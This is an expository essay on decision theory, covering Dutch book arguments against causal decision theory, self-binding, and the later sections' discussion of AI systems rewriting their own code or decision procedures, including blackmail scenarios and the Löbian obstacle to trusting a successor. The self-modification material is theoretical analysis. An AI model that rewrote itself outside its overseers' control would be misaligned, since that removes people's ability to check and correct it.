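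Demski came to this by thinking about how agents learn. *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)* (Demski, 2018) proposed that an agent should not be able to systematically correct its counterfactuals, which are its beliefs about what would happen if it took one action or another. His example is a rigged game of matching pennies. The agent picks heads or tails, and an opponent who has seen the choice makes sure that the agent wins 0 and that the other side would have won 1. A causal reasoner ends up picking whichever side it least expects itself to pick. It comes to value each side at ½, even though it wins 0 every time, so it would still play if it could receive ¼ for staying out. Demski suspected that a bookie could turn this kind of error into a Dutch book, and he had constructed one by January 2019.

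### When the two expectations differ

Suppose a delivery robot can take a valley road, which is always worth 12 units of utility, or a hill road. On 10% of days the robot has a fault that it cannot detect. The hill road is worth 11 without the fault and 1 with it. The fault also makes the robot more likely to take the hill road. Overall it takes the hill road on 10% of days, and on 70% of those days it has the fault. If *a* is taking the hill road, then

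edt(a) = 0.3 × 11 + 0.7 × 1 = 4

cdt(a) = 0.9 × 11 + 0.1 × 1 = 10

The conditional expectation uses the fault rate on hill-road days. The causal expectation uses the rate on all days, because taking the hill road does not cause the fault.

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, defines both expectations within the structural models that statisticians use to represent cause and effect. These models obey a rule called consistency: if an outside intervention sets something to the value it would have had anyway, everything else stays the same. So on a day when the robot takes the hill road, forcing it to take the hill road would change nothing, and the road's causal value averaged over those days alone is also 4. The figure of 10 comes from including the other days, on which the hill road would have been worth about 10.67:

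cdt(a) = P(a) × edt(a) + (1 − P(a)) × (average value *a* would have had on the other days)

= 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 10.67 = 10

If the robot always took the hill road, the second term would vanish and the two expectations would agree. When it takes that road only sometimes, the expectations can differ. Nothing is obviously wrong with that so far, since the causal figure is a correct answer to a question about all days. But Demski argues that an agent that bases its choices on this figure will make trades that lose money.

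### Buying a bet and selling it back

Let U be the utility the robot gets from its journey. In the morning, before the robot chooses a road, a bookie offers it a bet for 2d, where d is a small positive amount. If the robot takes the hill road, the bookie will pay it cdt(a) − U. In the contract, cdt(a) is a fixed number, here 10, so the robot receives 9 if the journey is worth 1 and owes 1 if it is worth 11. If the robot takes the valley road, the bet is void.

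On hill-road days U averages edt(a). Before the robot chooses, the bet is therefore worth

P(a) × (cdt(a) − edt(a)) = 0.1 × (10 − 4) = 0.6

The robot uses the conditional expectation here even if it follows CDT. It isn't choosing a road yet, so it treats its later journey as a future event and bets according to its credences. It will pay any price below 0.6, so d can be anything below 0.3. Suppose d is 0.25 and the robot pays 0.50.

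Later, while the robot is choosing its road, the bookie offers to buy the bet back for d. The robot now has four options, because it can take either road with or without selling. The sale is part of the act it is choosing, so CDT values it with the causal expectation. For the hill road, the bet is worth cdt(a) minus the causal expectation of U, which is also cdt(a), so it is worth 10 − 10 = 0. For the valley road, the bet is void and again worth nothing.

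| Option | Causal value of the journey | Causal value of the bet, or sale price | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill road, keep the bet | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Hill road, sell the bet | 10 | 0.25 | 10.25 |
| Valley road, keep the bet | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Valley road, sell the bet | 12 | 0.25 | 12.25 |

Selling is better by 0.25 for either road. The robot has then paid 0.50 and received 0.25, so it loses 0.25 whichever road it takes. It could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

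The bet can also be seen as insurance. If the robot holds the bet and takes the hill road, it ends up with 10, either as 11 − 1 or as 1 + 9. A robot that follows CDT already values the road at 10, so it places no value on this guarantee and will sell it for any positive price. But on the days when the robot takes the hill road, the guarantee is worth 6 on average. A robot that follows EDT would use that figure when considering the hill road and would keep the bet, so the bookie could not be sure of making money.

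When edt(a) is larger than cdt(a), the bookie reverses the sign and the bet pays U − cdt(a). Newcomb's problem is an example. Suppose an agent thinks it has a 10% chance of taking one box, and the predictor is 99% accurate. Its credence that the million is there is 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.108, so

cdt(one box) = $108,000

edt(one box) = $990,000

Before the choice, the bet is worth 0.1 × $882,000 = $88,200. During the choice, a CDT agent again values it at $0. The bookie can therefore sell the agent the bet for $80,000 and buy it back for $40,000, leaving the agent $40,000 worse off than if it had refused both trades. The ordinary two-boxer loses nothing, so a defender of CDT will ask where the 10% comes from.

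### How the loss depends on the action's probability

The agent buys the bet only if 2d is less than the bet's value beforehand, so d has to be less than half of P(a) times the difference between the two expectations. If that difference stays at 6, the figures are as follows:

| P(a) | Value of the bet beforehand | Limit on d |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 | below 0.3 |
| 0.001 | 0.006 | below 0.003 |
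| 0 | none | no positive d works |

The bookie could nearly double the loss by buying the bet back for almost nothing, but the loss would still shrink in proportion to P(a). In a traditional Dutch book argument, the size of a sure loss does not matter, but someone willing to tolerate small losses could also tolerate a large disagreement between the causal and conditional expectations for a rare enough action.

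The argument fails for two separate reasons when an action a has probability zero. The agent would not pay anything for a bet it is certain will be void, and edt(a) is undefined. Supplying a value for edt(a) would not solve the first problem, and Demski's strongest result about such actions falls short of a Dutch book. He presents his argument as a formal version of Paul Christiano's informal case for EDT. Christiano had already recognized the second problem. His *EDT vs CDT 2* (2018) notes that EDT can involve conditioning on the impossible and counts this as an important argument for CDT.

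### The earlier version

Demski's original argument, *Dutch-Booking CDT* (2019), orders the bets differently. The agent makes the first bet together with its choice and the second just after. His example is Death in Damascus with a Death who is never wrong. The man finishes deliberating evenly divided between staying and fleeing, so by CDT's calculation he has an even chance of surviving whichever he does.

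Demski adds a side bet that the man can make as part of his choice. It costs 1 and pays 3 if he survives. By the causal calculation this is worth 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5, so he takes it. After he acts, but before he sees anything new, he no longer treats his act as an intervention. He knows that Death foresaw which city he chose, so he sees no chance of surviving. The bookie now offers him 0.5 in return for a promise to pay 3 if he survives, and he accepts.

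| | He dies | He survives |
|---|---|---|
| First bet | −1 | +2 |
| Second bet | +0.5 | −2.5 |
| Total | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Foreseeing the second offer doesn't deter the man from taking the first bet. The bookie will make the second offer whether or not the man accepts the first, so by the man's causal calculation the first bet still adds 0.5 to his expected payoff.

Alex Appel, who was then working with Demski on related problems, objected that this works against CDT only in cases like Damascus. Suppose an agent can go left, which is worth 0, or right, which is worth −10. It would go right only if a cosmic ray hit it, and the hit would cost it another 1,000. The causal expectation of going right is about −10 and the conditional expectation is −1,010. To profit from this difference using the first version, the bookie has to get the agent to go right by offering a bet that pays more than 10 if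 it does. But then going right is the best option and the agent does it on purpose, so going right is no longer evidence of a cosmic ray and the two expectations no longer differ.

Demski replied by placing one bet before the decision and making the stakes too small to affect the decision. Suppose a ray has a one-in-a-million chance of hitting the agent, and always makes it go right if it hits. Beforehand, the agent pays a millionth of a unit for a promise of 2 units if it goes right and a ray has hit it. The promise has an expected value of two millionths, so this is a good price. While choosing, the agent intends to go left, where the promise is worthless, so it sells the promise back for a tenth of a millionth and loses nine tenths of a millionth overall.

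This reply doesn't fully support the general claim, because CDT recommends the sale only in combination with going left. If the agent goes right, the promise still has a causal value of about two millionths, so selling it for a tenth of a millionth would be a mistake. The later version fixes this by making the bet pay cdt(a) − U, which has a causal value of exactly zero if the agent does *a*.

In *When is CDT Dutch-Bookable?* (2019), Demski also asked for a general form of the argument and the assumptions it would need. His revised version of October 2020 sets out several assumptions, and his critics have focused on those.

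### Whether the bookie plays fair

Demski's bookie knows no more than the agent, as a fair test requires. It needs only cdt(a), edt(a) and P(a), which the agent also knows. It makes the same profit whichever road the robot takes, so it does not need the outside predictor that Oesterheld and Conitzer used.

The argument also assumes that adding the bets does not change the probability of each action. One commenter objected that a bet on the hill road could give the robot a reason to take it or avoid it, so the robot should price the bet using the probability that it will take the hill road *if it buys the bet*. Demski replied that CDT values the bet at zero by the time the robot chooses, so holding it does not favour either road. He added that the bookie can scale everything down until the bets are too small to outweigh the difference between the roads. He conceded that this isn't completely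 convincing, because it fails if, for example, the options are exactly tied, as they are in Damascus. In that case, however, selling the bet adds the same amount to both options, so they stay tied.

Ordinary Dutch book arguments need a similar assumption. Schwarz gives the example of someone who has staked a large sum on not making any more bets that day and would therefore refuse a small bet at any price. Nobody concludes from this that her credences are immune to criticism. Demski makes the same point with elections, where people who bet on the result can also vote. Someone who accepts Dutch book arguments elsewhere would have to explain why an agent's own actions are different.

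Demski mentions an answer philosophers give to anyone who thinks they *are* different. In it, an imp sits on your shoulder and predicts what you will do without influencing you. The argument is that the imp's credences about your actions should obey the laws of probability, so yours should too. The commenter pointed out that the imp never has to choose an action, so nobody could make it the second offer. Demski agreed and said he had never thought the imp argument was very strong.

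The third assumption is that the agent learns nothing between the two offers. Demski argues that considering an action is different from finding out that one will do it, so the robot does not gain information that could justify a new price when it supposes that it is taking the hill road. Demski adds that new information would not help anyway, because the robot sells whichever road it considers. It can be sensible to buy a ticket to an outdoor concert and sell it at a loss if the forecast turns bad, but not if you know when you buy it that you will sell it at a loss whatever the forecast.

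AlexMennen, another commenter, showed that the Dutch book depends on this assumption. Suppose a road report arrives between the two offers and lowers the causal expectation of the hill road from 10 to 7. The bet still pays 10 − U, so it now has a causal value of 3 if the robot takes the hill road, and selling it for 0.25 no longer looks good in every case. The bookie could rewrite the contract to use the causal expectation at the time the robot chooses. But if the robot is unsure of its route only because it is waiting for the report, it will know its route by then. AlexMennen argues that the rewritten bet would have value only if the robot took a road that looked worse to it at the time. The robot knows it won't do this, so it won't buy the bet. For the Dutch book to work, the robot must be unsure of its action for some reason other than the news it is waiting for.

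### If the action happens only by accident

Exploration could be such a reason. An agent that explores takes every available action with at least a small probability, and it decides only which action gets the remaining probability. AlexMennen's main objection is that the Dutch book fails against this kind of agent.

CDT favours the valley road every day, by 12 to 10, so suppose the robot always tries to take it. It ends up on the hill road only when something overrides its choice. It still buys the bet in the morning, and when it chooses the valley road it also chooses to sell. But when something else sends it over the hill, it doesn't get to choose to sell, so it still has the bet when it pays out.

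| | Share of days | Average result of the bets |
|---|---|---|
| Valley road, bet sold | 90% | −0.50 + 0.25 = −0.25 |
| Hill road, bet kept | 10% | −0.50 + 6 = +5.50 |
| All days | | +0.325 |

The robot usually loses a little and occasionally wins a lot, and it comes out ahead on average. AlexMennen also considered an agent that can partly control what it does with the bet when its choice of road fails. He argued that this agent would keep the bet, because cdt(a) describes what would happen if it *intended* to take the hill road, and it intended something else.

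Demski accepts that this robot does not lose money, but he thinks the objection confuses the agent's procedure with the rule by which we judge its choices. That rule, CDT, is supposed to advise every kind of agent, including those that explore. If the robot is going to take the hill road, CDT still ranks doing so and selling the bet (10.25) above doing so and keeping it (10), so it recommends the losing trade even if this robot never makes it. Demski adds that causalists are in no position to object, because they use the same kind of argument against EDT. They criticise EDT with a case in which a medical condition causes both smoking and cancer, though it is hard to see how the condition could influence the choices of an agent that strictly followed either theory. They defend the example by saying that a decision theory has to give good advice to many kinds of agent.

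Whether Demski's answer works depends on what counts as an option. Another commenter suggested treating the agent's *choice* as its action, and anything that interferes with the choice, such as a seizure, as part of the environment. CDT would then evaluate choosing the hill road and choosing the valley road, but not journeys the robot did not choose. This seems a reasonable way to treat accidents, and if it is right, Demski's answer requires the agent to give some probability to *choosing* the hill road. He thinks realistic agents usually give some probability to each choice. Even a deterministic program may be unsure what it will choose until it finishes calculating.

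But an agent's uncertainty may not last until it acts. Arif Ahmed's Psycho Insurance, another supposed Dutch book against CDT, shows how much this can matter. An agent chooses whether to press a button. Pressing loses $1 if a reliable predictor expected the agent to press, and wins $1 otherwise. The agent can then bet that the prediction was right, winning $0.50 if it was and losing $1.50 if it wasn't.

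| Plan | Predicted to press | Predicted not to press |
|---|---|---|
| Press, then bet | −$0.50 | −$0.50 |
| Press, don't bet | −$1.00 | +$1.00 |
| Don't press, then bet | −$1.50 | +$0.50 |
| Don't press, don't bet | $0 | $0 |

The agent will take the bet at the second stage because it trusts the predictor. If the agent starts out more than 50% confident that the predictor expected it to press, then pressing seems to be the right choice under CDT, and the agent loses $0.50 for certain.

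Schwarz, in *A dutch book against CDT?*, replies that the agent should let its beliefs settle before it acts. As it becomes more confident that it will leave the button alone, it also becomes more confident that the predictor expected this. Leaving the button alone and then betting is a stable state worth $0.50, while the other stable states are worth −$0.50 and $0. Schwarz is inclined to say that CDT requires the best one. He concedes that a more permissive form of CDT might allow the agent to settle on pressing, but he doubts even this, because an agent that is sure it will press can reason that, if it had not pressed, it would have believed the prediction was wrong, declined the bet and had $0 instead of a loss.

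The same reply protects an agent from Demski's bets to the extent that deliberation makes it certain of one action. It doesn't protect the man in the Damascus case, because he stays evenly divided between the cities and his two expectations still differ. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, each city has a causal expectation of 0.5 and a conditional expectation of 0. A bet on either city is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to him beforehand and nothing while he is choosing. The bookie can therefore sell him the bet beforehand for 2d and buy it back for d while he is choosing, for a profit of up to 0.125.

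### A constraint on counterfactuals

Demski leaned for a time toward taking this as an argument for replacing CDT with EDT, but in the revised version he concludes only that the two expectations should agree for any action with a probability above zero. By "CDT" he means any theory that values actions by what would happen if the agent took them, whether or not the "would" tracks physical causes. The bookie profits only when the two expectations disagree, so such a theory can avoid the loss if its counterfactuals are right, and the Dutch book is a way to test them.

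*A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (2020) supports the idea that the fault lies in CDT's counterfactuals. It concerns a version of the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a subject wakes once or twice depending on a coin toss and cannot remember any earlier waking. Philosophers disagree about whether, on waking, she should give heads a probability of one half or one third. Christopher Hitchcock had published a Dutch book against causal reasoners who say one half, and this paper adds one against those who say one third. It attributes the loss to CDT letting the values of outcomes the agent knows are impossible influence its decision. The man in Damascus makes this mistake if Death is never wrong. He knows he will not survive, yet survival contributes half a unit to the causal value of each city.

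Demski gives two reasons for keeping counterfactuals at all. Counterfactuals can assign a value to an action with probability zero, where the conditional expectation is undefined. They can also give the right answer in Troll Bridge, a puzzle that he thinks agents get wrong when they use conditional expectations directly.

Most philosophers who defend CDT would still regard this as a defeat. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that gave any nonzero probability to taking one box would have to value doing so at $990,000, and would then take one box. But if the predictor knows no more about the agent's choice than the agent does, the choice gives the agent no new evidence about the prediction, so the two expectations agree and both theories recommend taking both boxes. An agent that is certain it will take both boxes can also keep that plan. The argument does not apply to its beliefs about taking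 one box because, as Demski noted in 2018, nobody can make a Dutch book out of beliefs that are all conditional on something that never happens.

Demski has also doubted whether the Dutch book is the right kind of evidence. Its bets exploit a failure of dynamic consistency, in which the agent wants its later self to act differently from how that later self will want to act. In *CDT=EDT=UDT* (2019), he points out that both CDT and EDT fail in this way in some problems, and asks why a failure that only CDT exhibits should get special weight. He thought that taking dynamic consistency seriously led beyond both theories to updateless decision theory, which tells an agent to follow the policy it would have chosen before making any observations.

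The revised version contains a partial answer. If payoffs depend only on what the agent actually does, and not on what it would have done in other circumstances, then EDT is dynamically consistent. The agent values each later option in advance at the conditional expectation it will have when it chooses, multiplied by the probability of reaching that point. The multiplication does not change which option is best, so the agent's preference stays the same when the choice arrives. Newcomb's problem meets the condition on payoffs, but CDT is dynamically inconsistent there, because before the predictor looks, a causal reasoner wants to commit to taking one box, and afterwards it wants both.

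A causalist can reply that this is the wrong test. If the causal reasoner could change its later act without changing the prediction, it would not want to, because one box would then be worth $1,000 less than two. By that definition, CDT is also consistent. Demski finds the definition less useful because the same agent would bind itself in advance if doing so affected the prediction. His first Dutch book also depends on ruling out self-binding. By his own causal reasoning, the man in Damascus would be better off if he could stop himself from making the second trade, so Demski has to stipulate that he can't.

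## The case for escaping exploitation by self-modification or binding

Some schemes for exploiting causal reasoners work only because the agent can't bind its later choices. Demski has to stipulate that the man in Damascus cannot stop himself from making the second trade, and Oesterheld and Conitzer stipulate that their buyer cannot settle on Monday what it will do on Tuesday. An embedded agent may be able to bind itself in these ways. Its later choices will depend on parts of itself that it can access now, so it could fix one of those choices in advance or rewrite the procedure that will make them.

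Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) describes a case in which binding oneself would help. Many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a 33-in-34 chance of $2,500, yet prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. Suppose a host rolls a hundred-sided die at noon and ends the game unless it shows 34 or less. Five minutes later he pays out according to a switch, which is set either to the certain $2,400 or to the 33-in-34 gamble. Before noon, a player with these preferences will pay a penny to set the switch to the gamble, because the whole game then offers a 33% chance of $2,500. If the game continues after the roll, he will pay another penny to set it back. A player who foresees this can save his pennies by leaving the switch alone, but to get the gamble he wanted before noon, he would have to set the switch to it and jam it there.

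### Whether a capable agent would repair itself

A clever enough agent might fix such weaknesses by itself. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, reports an argument from early work, citing Steve Omohundro, that an exploitable AI system will usually have a reason to change itself and, because it is made of code, can do so more easily than a human can. Yudkowsky similarly argues that on a large class of problems, followers of CDT or EDT who could rewrite themselves would choose to imitate an agent that uses his timeless decision theory. Such an agent treats its choice as the output of a computation that may be running in several places, including inside a predictor's model of the agent. It picks the output it would like every instance of the computation to give, and so takes one box in Newcomb's problem.

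Bales is not convinced that we should expect AI systems to modify themselves in this way. He discusses agents whose preferences break the axioms of expected utility theory, like the academic in the dean's office. Such an agent loses nothing by being exploitable unless someone knows its preferences, wants to take advantage of them and has the right goods to trade. An agent that closed off every money pump would still be open to fraud, threats and better-informed traders, so it might do better to put the effort into learning about financial markets. Perfect consistency also takes a lot of computation.

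Company boards are his example of exploitable agents that survive under pressure. If Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, the board's majority preferences are circular. Boards still vote this way in highly competitive markets, presumably because the weakness rarely does them much harm or because majority voting has other benefits.

Self-modification can also look like a mistake to the agent considering it. The academic might break the cycle in his preferences by making himself prefer being a full professor to being an assistant professor. But he would then pay to be a full professor rather than an assistant, which by his current preferences is paying to be worse off. He has to weigh that against the dean's fees.

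These doubts have less force when the agent is a program and the exploiter has its code, and Bales allows that access to source code might make some kinds of exploitation more likely. He ends up with the weaker claim that the pressure to be competent will push AI systems towards being less exploitable, especially in situations they often meet or where the danger is serious.

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that agents with incomplete preferences may be able to avoid money pumps without any repair. An agent's preferences are incomplete if it ranks neither of two options above the other but doesn't consider them exactly equal either, so adding a small bonus to one doesn't make the agent prefer it. A collector might feel this way about a painting and a sculpture. She owns the painting and swaps it for the sculpture, then swaps the sculpture, plus a $20 fee, for the painting.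 She had no preference against either swap, but together they leave her $20 poorer.

Under Thornley's policy, an agent never chooses an option that it likes less than one it has already turned down. The collector turned down the painting without a fee, so she won't accept it with one, and she keeps the sculpture. She never has to act against a preference, because she has none between the sculpture and the painting with the fee. The academic would have to, because he strictly prefers the last of the dean's swaps and the policy requires him to refuse it. The policy would not help the buyer in the Adversarial Offer either, because he has turned nothing down before buying a box. It also makes the right choice depend on the past, since a collector who had owned only the sculpture could make the second swap. Bales suspects that money pumps do count against incomplete preferences when the aim is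 only to model how a system behaves, but he does not settle the question.

### Binding before and after the prediction

A follower of CDT has no circle in its preferences to remove. What it can usefully change is what a predictor will find. Suppose that in Newcomb's problem the predictor scans the agent on Friday, with 99% accuracy, and the agent chooses on Saturday. On Thursday the agent has a chance to bind itself to taking only the opaque box. The binding will show up in the scan, so it will cause the predictor to put the million in. If the agent stays free, it knows that it will take both boxes. So

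cdt(bind to one box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

cdt(stay free) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

and it would pay up to $979,000 to be bound. By Saturday the predictor has filled the box. Binding itself would now only cost the agent the extra $1,000, so it would refuse the binding even as a gift. An agent that had bound itself on Thursday would now pay up to $1,000 to be released. The binding has to be strong enough to withstand this, because a predictor who foresaw the release would leave the box empty.

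Yudkowsky points out that CDT favours binding in only some of the problems where an action is evidence of a bad outcome. In one of his examples, a gene causes throat abscesses and also makes people chew gum, which gives some protection against the abscesses. A CDT agent doesn't want to bind itself to avoid gum, however early it gets the chance, because no commitment will change its genes. It wants to bind itself in Newcomb's problem only because the predictor will respond to the commitment.

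An agent that can rewrite itself may prefer to choose one procedure for all its future problems instead of binding itself separately for each one. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, argue that CDT would choose a procedure that always does whatever would have been best by a causal calculation made at the moment of the change. In Newcomb's problem, this successor takes one box if the predictor scans it after the change, since the new procedure can then influence the prediction, but takes both if the predictor relies on an earlier scan.

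The same thing happens when an agent meets its own copy. Soares and Fallenstein use a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. A causal agent that is about to be copied will rewrite itself to cooperate with the copy, because the copy will inherit the change and both will get 2 instead of 1. But suppose its first chance to rewrite itself comes just after the copying. If the copy cooperates with probability *q*, cooperating is worth 2q and defecting is worth 2q + 1, so the agent does not rewrite itself. The copy does the same, and each gets 1.

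This qualifies Yudkowsky's claim. A causal agent would imitate a timeless one only on problems that begin after the change.

### EDT and the transparent boxes

EDT also sometimes favours binding, though the opportunity lasts longer. Gibbard and Harper described a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent, so the agent sees what they contain before choosing. Once it has looked, its choice gives it no further evidence about the million. Taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if the million is there, and $1,000 instead of nothing if it isn't. A follower of EDT therefore takes both boxes whatever it sees. A 99% accurate predictor will usually foresee this, so the agent can expect only $11,000.

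Before it looks, the agent would prefer to be bound to take one box whatever it sees. Binding itself would be strong evidence that the million is there, so it would expect $990,000. This holds even if the predictor has already filled the boxes, because an act can be evidence about the past even though it can't affect it.

| When the agent can first bind itself | Follower of CDT | Follower of EDT |
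|---|---|---|
| Before the predictor's scan | Binds itself to one box | Binds itself to one box |
| After the scan, before seeing the boxes | Stays free | Binds itself to one box |
| After seeing the boxes | Stays free | Stays free |

Someone can also take money from an EDT agent that has missed its chance to modify or bind itself. In an example from Soares and Fallenstein, an AI system that trades shares assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether the scandal is real and perfectly predicts how the system would respond to a letter that asks for $100 million and explains the scheme. She sends the letter only if there is no scandal and the system will pay, or there is a scandal and it won't.

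When the letter arrives, paying means there is no scandal, and refusing means there is one. Losing $100 million is better news than losing $150 million, so EDT recommends paying, although the payment does not prevent a scandal. Before any letter arrives, however, the agent expects to lose far more if it is going to pay than if it is going to refuse. An agent that is going to pay will almost always receive the letter, and its expected loss is 0.996 × $100 million plus 0.004 × $150 million, or $100.2 million. An agent that is going to refuse has an expected loss of only $0.6 million, from the possible scandal. A follower of EDT would therefore spend up to $99.6 million to bind itself to refusing. A follower of CDT would refuse without being bound.

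### Binding in the Adversarial Offer

The seller in the Adversarial Offer makes her prediction on Sunday, lets the buyer opt out for $0.20 on Monday, and sells the boxes on Tuesday. How much binding can help a causal buyer depends on when it becomes possible.

On Saturday the buyer can still influence the prediction. If it binds itself to buying a particular box, the seller will probably foresee this and leave that box empty, so the buyer expects to lose $0.25. If it doesn't bind itself, it will pay the $0.20 fee on Monday to opt out. It therefore binds itself to declining both boxes and the opt-out, and loses nothing to the seller.

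By Monday the prediction has already been made. The buyer can bind itself to paying the fee, buying B1, buying B2 or doing nothing at all. Doing nothing is always $0.20 better than paying the fee, so it won't pay. But binding lets the buyer make Tuesday's choice on Monday, and it evaluates a purchase just as it would have on Tuesday. At least one box looks worth $0.50 more than its price, so it binds itself to buying that box.

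| First chance to bind | What the buyer does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday | Binds itself to declining everything | $0 |
| Monday | Binds itself to buying a box | −$0.25 on average |
| Never | Pays for the way out | −$0.20 for certain |

Binding on Monday removes the sure loss but not the expected loss. By the seller's figures, the buyer is five cents worse off on average than if it had paid the fee.

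Oesterheld and Conitzer think that wanting to bind oneself only sometimes counts against a theory. In Newcomb's problem, the agent loses its influence over the box between Thursday and Saturday, which gives a causal reasoner a reason to change its mind. A follower of EDT has a similar reason in the transparent version, because once it sees the boxes, its choice no longer provides evidence about their contents. But nothing similar happens between Monday and Tuesday, and the buyer changes its mind only because CDT treats a choice differently once the time comes to make it. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider this inconsistency much harder to defend, particularly because it leads to a Dutch book.

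The buyer may also have to pay to bind itself. On Saturday, it would pay up to $0.20 for a device that made it decline, so the device's owner could charge it nearly as much as the seller would have taken. The philosopher Edward McClennen, whose work Yudkowsky discusses, concluded that it is better to be resolute, meaning able to carry out a plan without paying to restrain oneself.

### Acting on the plan one would have chosen

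A resolute form of CDT, which Oesterheld and Conitzer call policy-CDT, would have the buyer act as if it had bound itself, even though it had no way to do so. Policy-CDT evaluates whole plans instead of single acts, and at each later point it follows the plan that CDT would have committed to at the start. The best plan, as judged on Monday, doesn't include paying the fee, so the buyer escapes the sure loss. The original Adversarial Offer has only one decision, so policy-CDT recommends the same act as CDT, and the buyer still loses $0.25 on average.

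The theory needs to specify when the start is, and one natural answer is just before the agent's first decision in the problem. Oesterheld and Conitzer test this with a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint. The predictor scans the agent on Friday, and the agent chooses its boxes on Saturday. On Thursday a CDT agent would have wanted to commit to taking one box, so a policy-CDT agent takes one box on Saturday. Without the peppermint decision, the agent's first decision would be on Saturday, and it would take both boxes. For the peppermint decision to have this effect, the agent only needs to have given some small probability on Thursday to a predictor coming. A causal reasoner will find it hard to accept that having an earlier decision about a peppermint changes how many boxes the agent should take.

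They also imagine that the buyer's wife makes Monday's decision. The couple share a bank account, have the same beliefs and use the same decision theory. If both follow ordinary CDT, she pays the $0.20 to prevent her husband from buying a box. It is unclear what policy-CDT recommends. If his plan begins with his own first decision, on Tuesday, he will buy a box and she has reason to pay. If the two of them count as carrying out one plan, she should keep the money, but the theory would then need a rule for when two people's decisions belong to the same plan.

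Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, proposes cohesive decision theory, which avoids the peppermint problem by using the agent's initial credences and utilities for every decision. The theory uses them to rank complete strategies, each of which assigns an act to every decision the agent could face. The agent then performs the act that the best strategy assigns to its present situation. It can still respond to what it has learned, because a strategy may assign different acts depending on the agent's evidence. Meacham admits that using a person's first actual credences seems arbitrary, and prefers the credences she ought to have had before receiving any evidence.

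His rule has an awkward consequence for people who don't trust themselves. Suppose an alcoholic likes the atmosphere at his local bar but expects to start drinking if he goes. The best strategy is to go and not drink, so under the rule he should go. Under ordinary EDT and CDT, he should stay at home because he expects to drink at the bar.

### Predictors who have already looked

An agent cannot bind itself before it exists. Meacham considers a Newcomb predictor who decides what to put in the box before the agent is born. A follower of CDT never gets a chance to influence the prediction, so being able to bind itself doesn't help, and it takes both boxes, while a follower of EDT would still take only one.

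Soares and Fallenstein show how this limit can be used to extract money. In their basic scheme, a researcher obtains an AI system's code and can release a virus that will cost her and the system $150 million each unless the system pays her $100 million. She is cautious and will release it only if she is confident of being paid. Once the virus is out, paying costs the system less than the damage would, so a system that follows CDT pays. If it could have bound itself to refusing before she took the code, it would have done so, and she would not have released the virus.

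In retro blackmail, the researcher has only the system's *original* code. The system knows this and has a chance to rewrite itself before she decides, and she has to work out from the original code what it will do with that chance. A commitment to refuse would plainly be useful if she could foresee it. But the causal calculation goes against it:

- If the original code leads to refusal, she won't release the virus, and the change makes no difference.
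- If the original code leads to payment, she will release the virus, and the change means losing $150 million instead of $100 million.

The system's present decision has no causal influence on how the original code behaves when the researcher examines it, so the change can never help and may cost $50 million. The system therefore leaves itself unchanged, the researcher predicts this, and she gets her money. Soares and Fallenstein add that if the system is sure the original code leads to payment, it would give up as much as $49 million to stop someone else from making the change. The successor that CDT would choose doesn't escape either, because the system's original code is a fact about the past from its first moment onwards.

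The system might reason differently if the researcher predicts its behaviour by running its code, because it could then suspect that it is the copy she is running. If it is the copy, committing to refuse would stop the attack. If the system gave that possibility a probability of one half and cared about the real system's money, it would weigh a saving of at least $100 million against a cost of about $50 million. This reasoning doesn't apply if the researcher analyses the code without running it, because there is then no copy.

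Soares and Fallenstein use retro blackmail to argue that programmers cannot rely on a system to correct its own decision theory. Such a system chooses improvements by the standard it already has, and by that standard it should keep the flaw.

### Trusting the altered agent

Even an agent that wants to change itself has to judge whether the new version will act well. This is easy if the change only commits the agent to a single act, such as taking one box, but harder if the new version will reason about situations that the old one cannot foresee.

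Suppose an agent acts only when it has proved from a set of axioms that the action is safe, and it wants to hand over to a successor that uses the same axioms and the same test. To approve the successor, it would have to prove that every action the successor proves safe is safe. This means proving from its axioms, for every statement of the form "this action is safe", that if the axioms prove the statement, then the statement is true. But the logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that sufficiently strong axioms can prove this about a statement only if they prove the statement itself. An agent that could approve its successor this way could therefore prove every action safe, including dangerous ones.

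So an agent with sound axioms cannot give this kind of blanket approval to a successor as strong as itself. It can approve one with weaker axioms, but that successor could approve only a still weaker one, and so on. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this difficulty the Löbian obstacle in 2013. The obstacle applies to agents that demand proof. An agent that accepts strong evidence instead, as people do when they hire someone, may avoid it, but at some risk of approving a bad change.

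Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, calculate how much damage small errors can do. Their agent takes one action at each time step and can also change itself in any way. Each step yields a utility between 0 and 1, and the agent discounts the future by a factor γ, which is less than 1, so a unit of utility one step later counts for only γ units now. The most it can get from any point onwards is therefore 1/(1 − γ). The table gives their bounds on how much of this an agent with a small imperfection of size ε can lose, measured from step *t*. In the last column, γ is 0.99, so the most the agent could lose is 100, and ε is 0.001.

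| Imperfection | Greatest loss | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Its choices fall short of the best by up to ε | The smaller of ε/γ^(t−1) and 1/(1 − γ) | 0.001 at step 1, 0.15 at step 501, 23 at step 1,001 |
| Its utility function is slightly wrong | 2ε/(1 − γ) | 0.2 at any step |
| Its beliefs are slightly wrong | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | 18 at any step |

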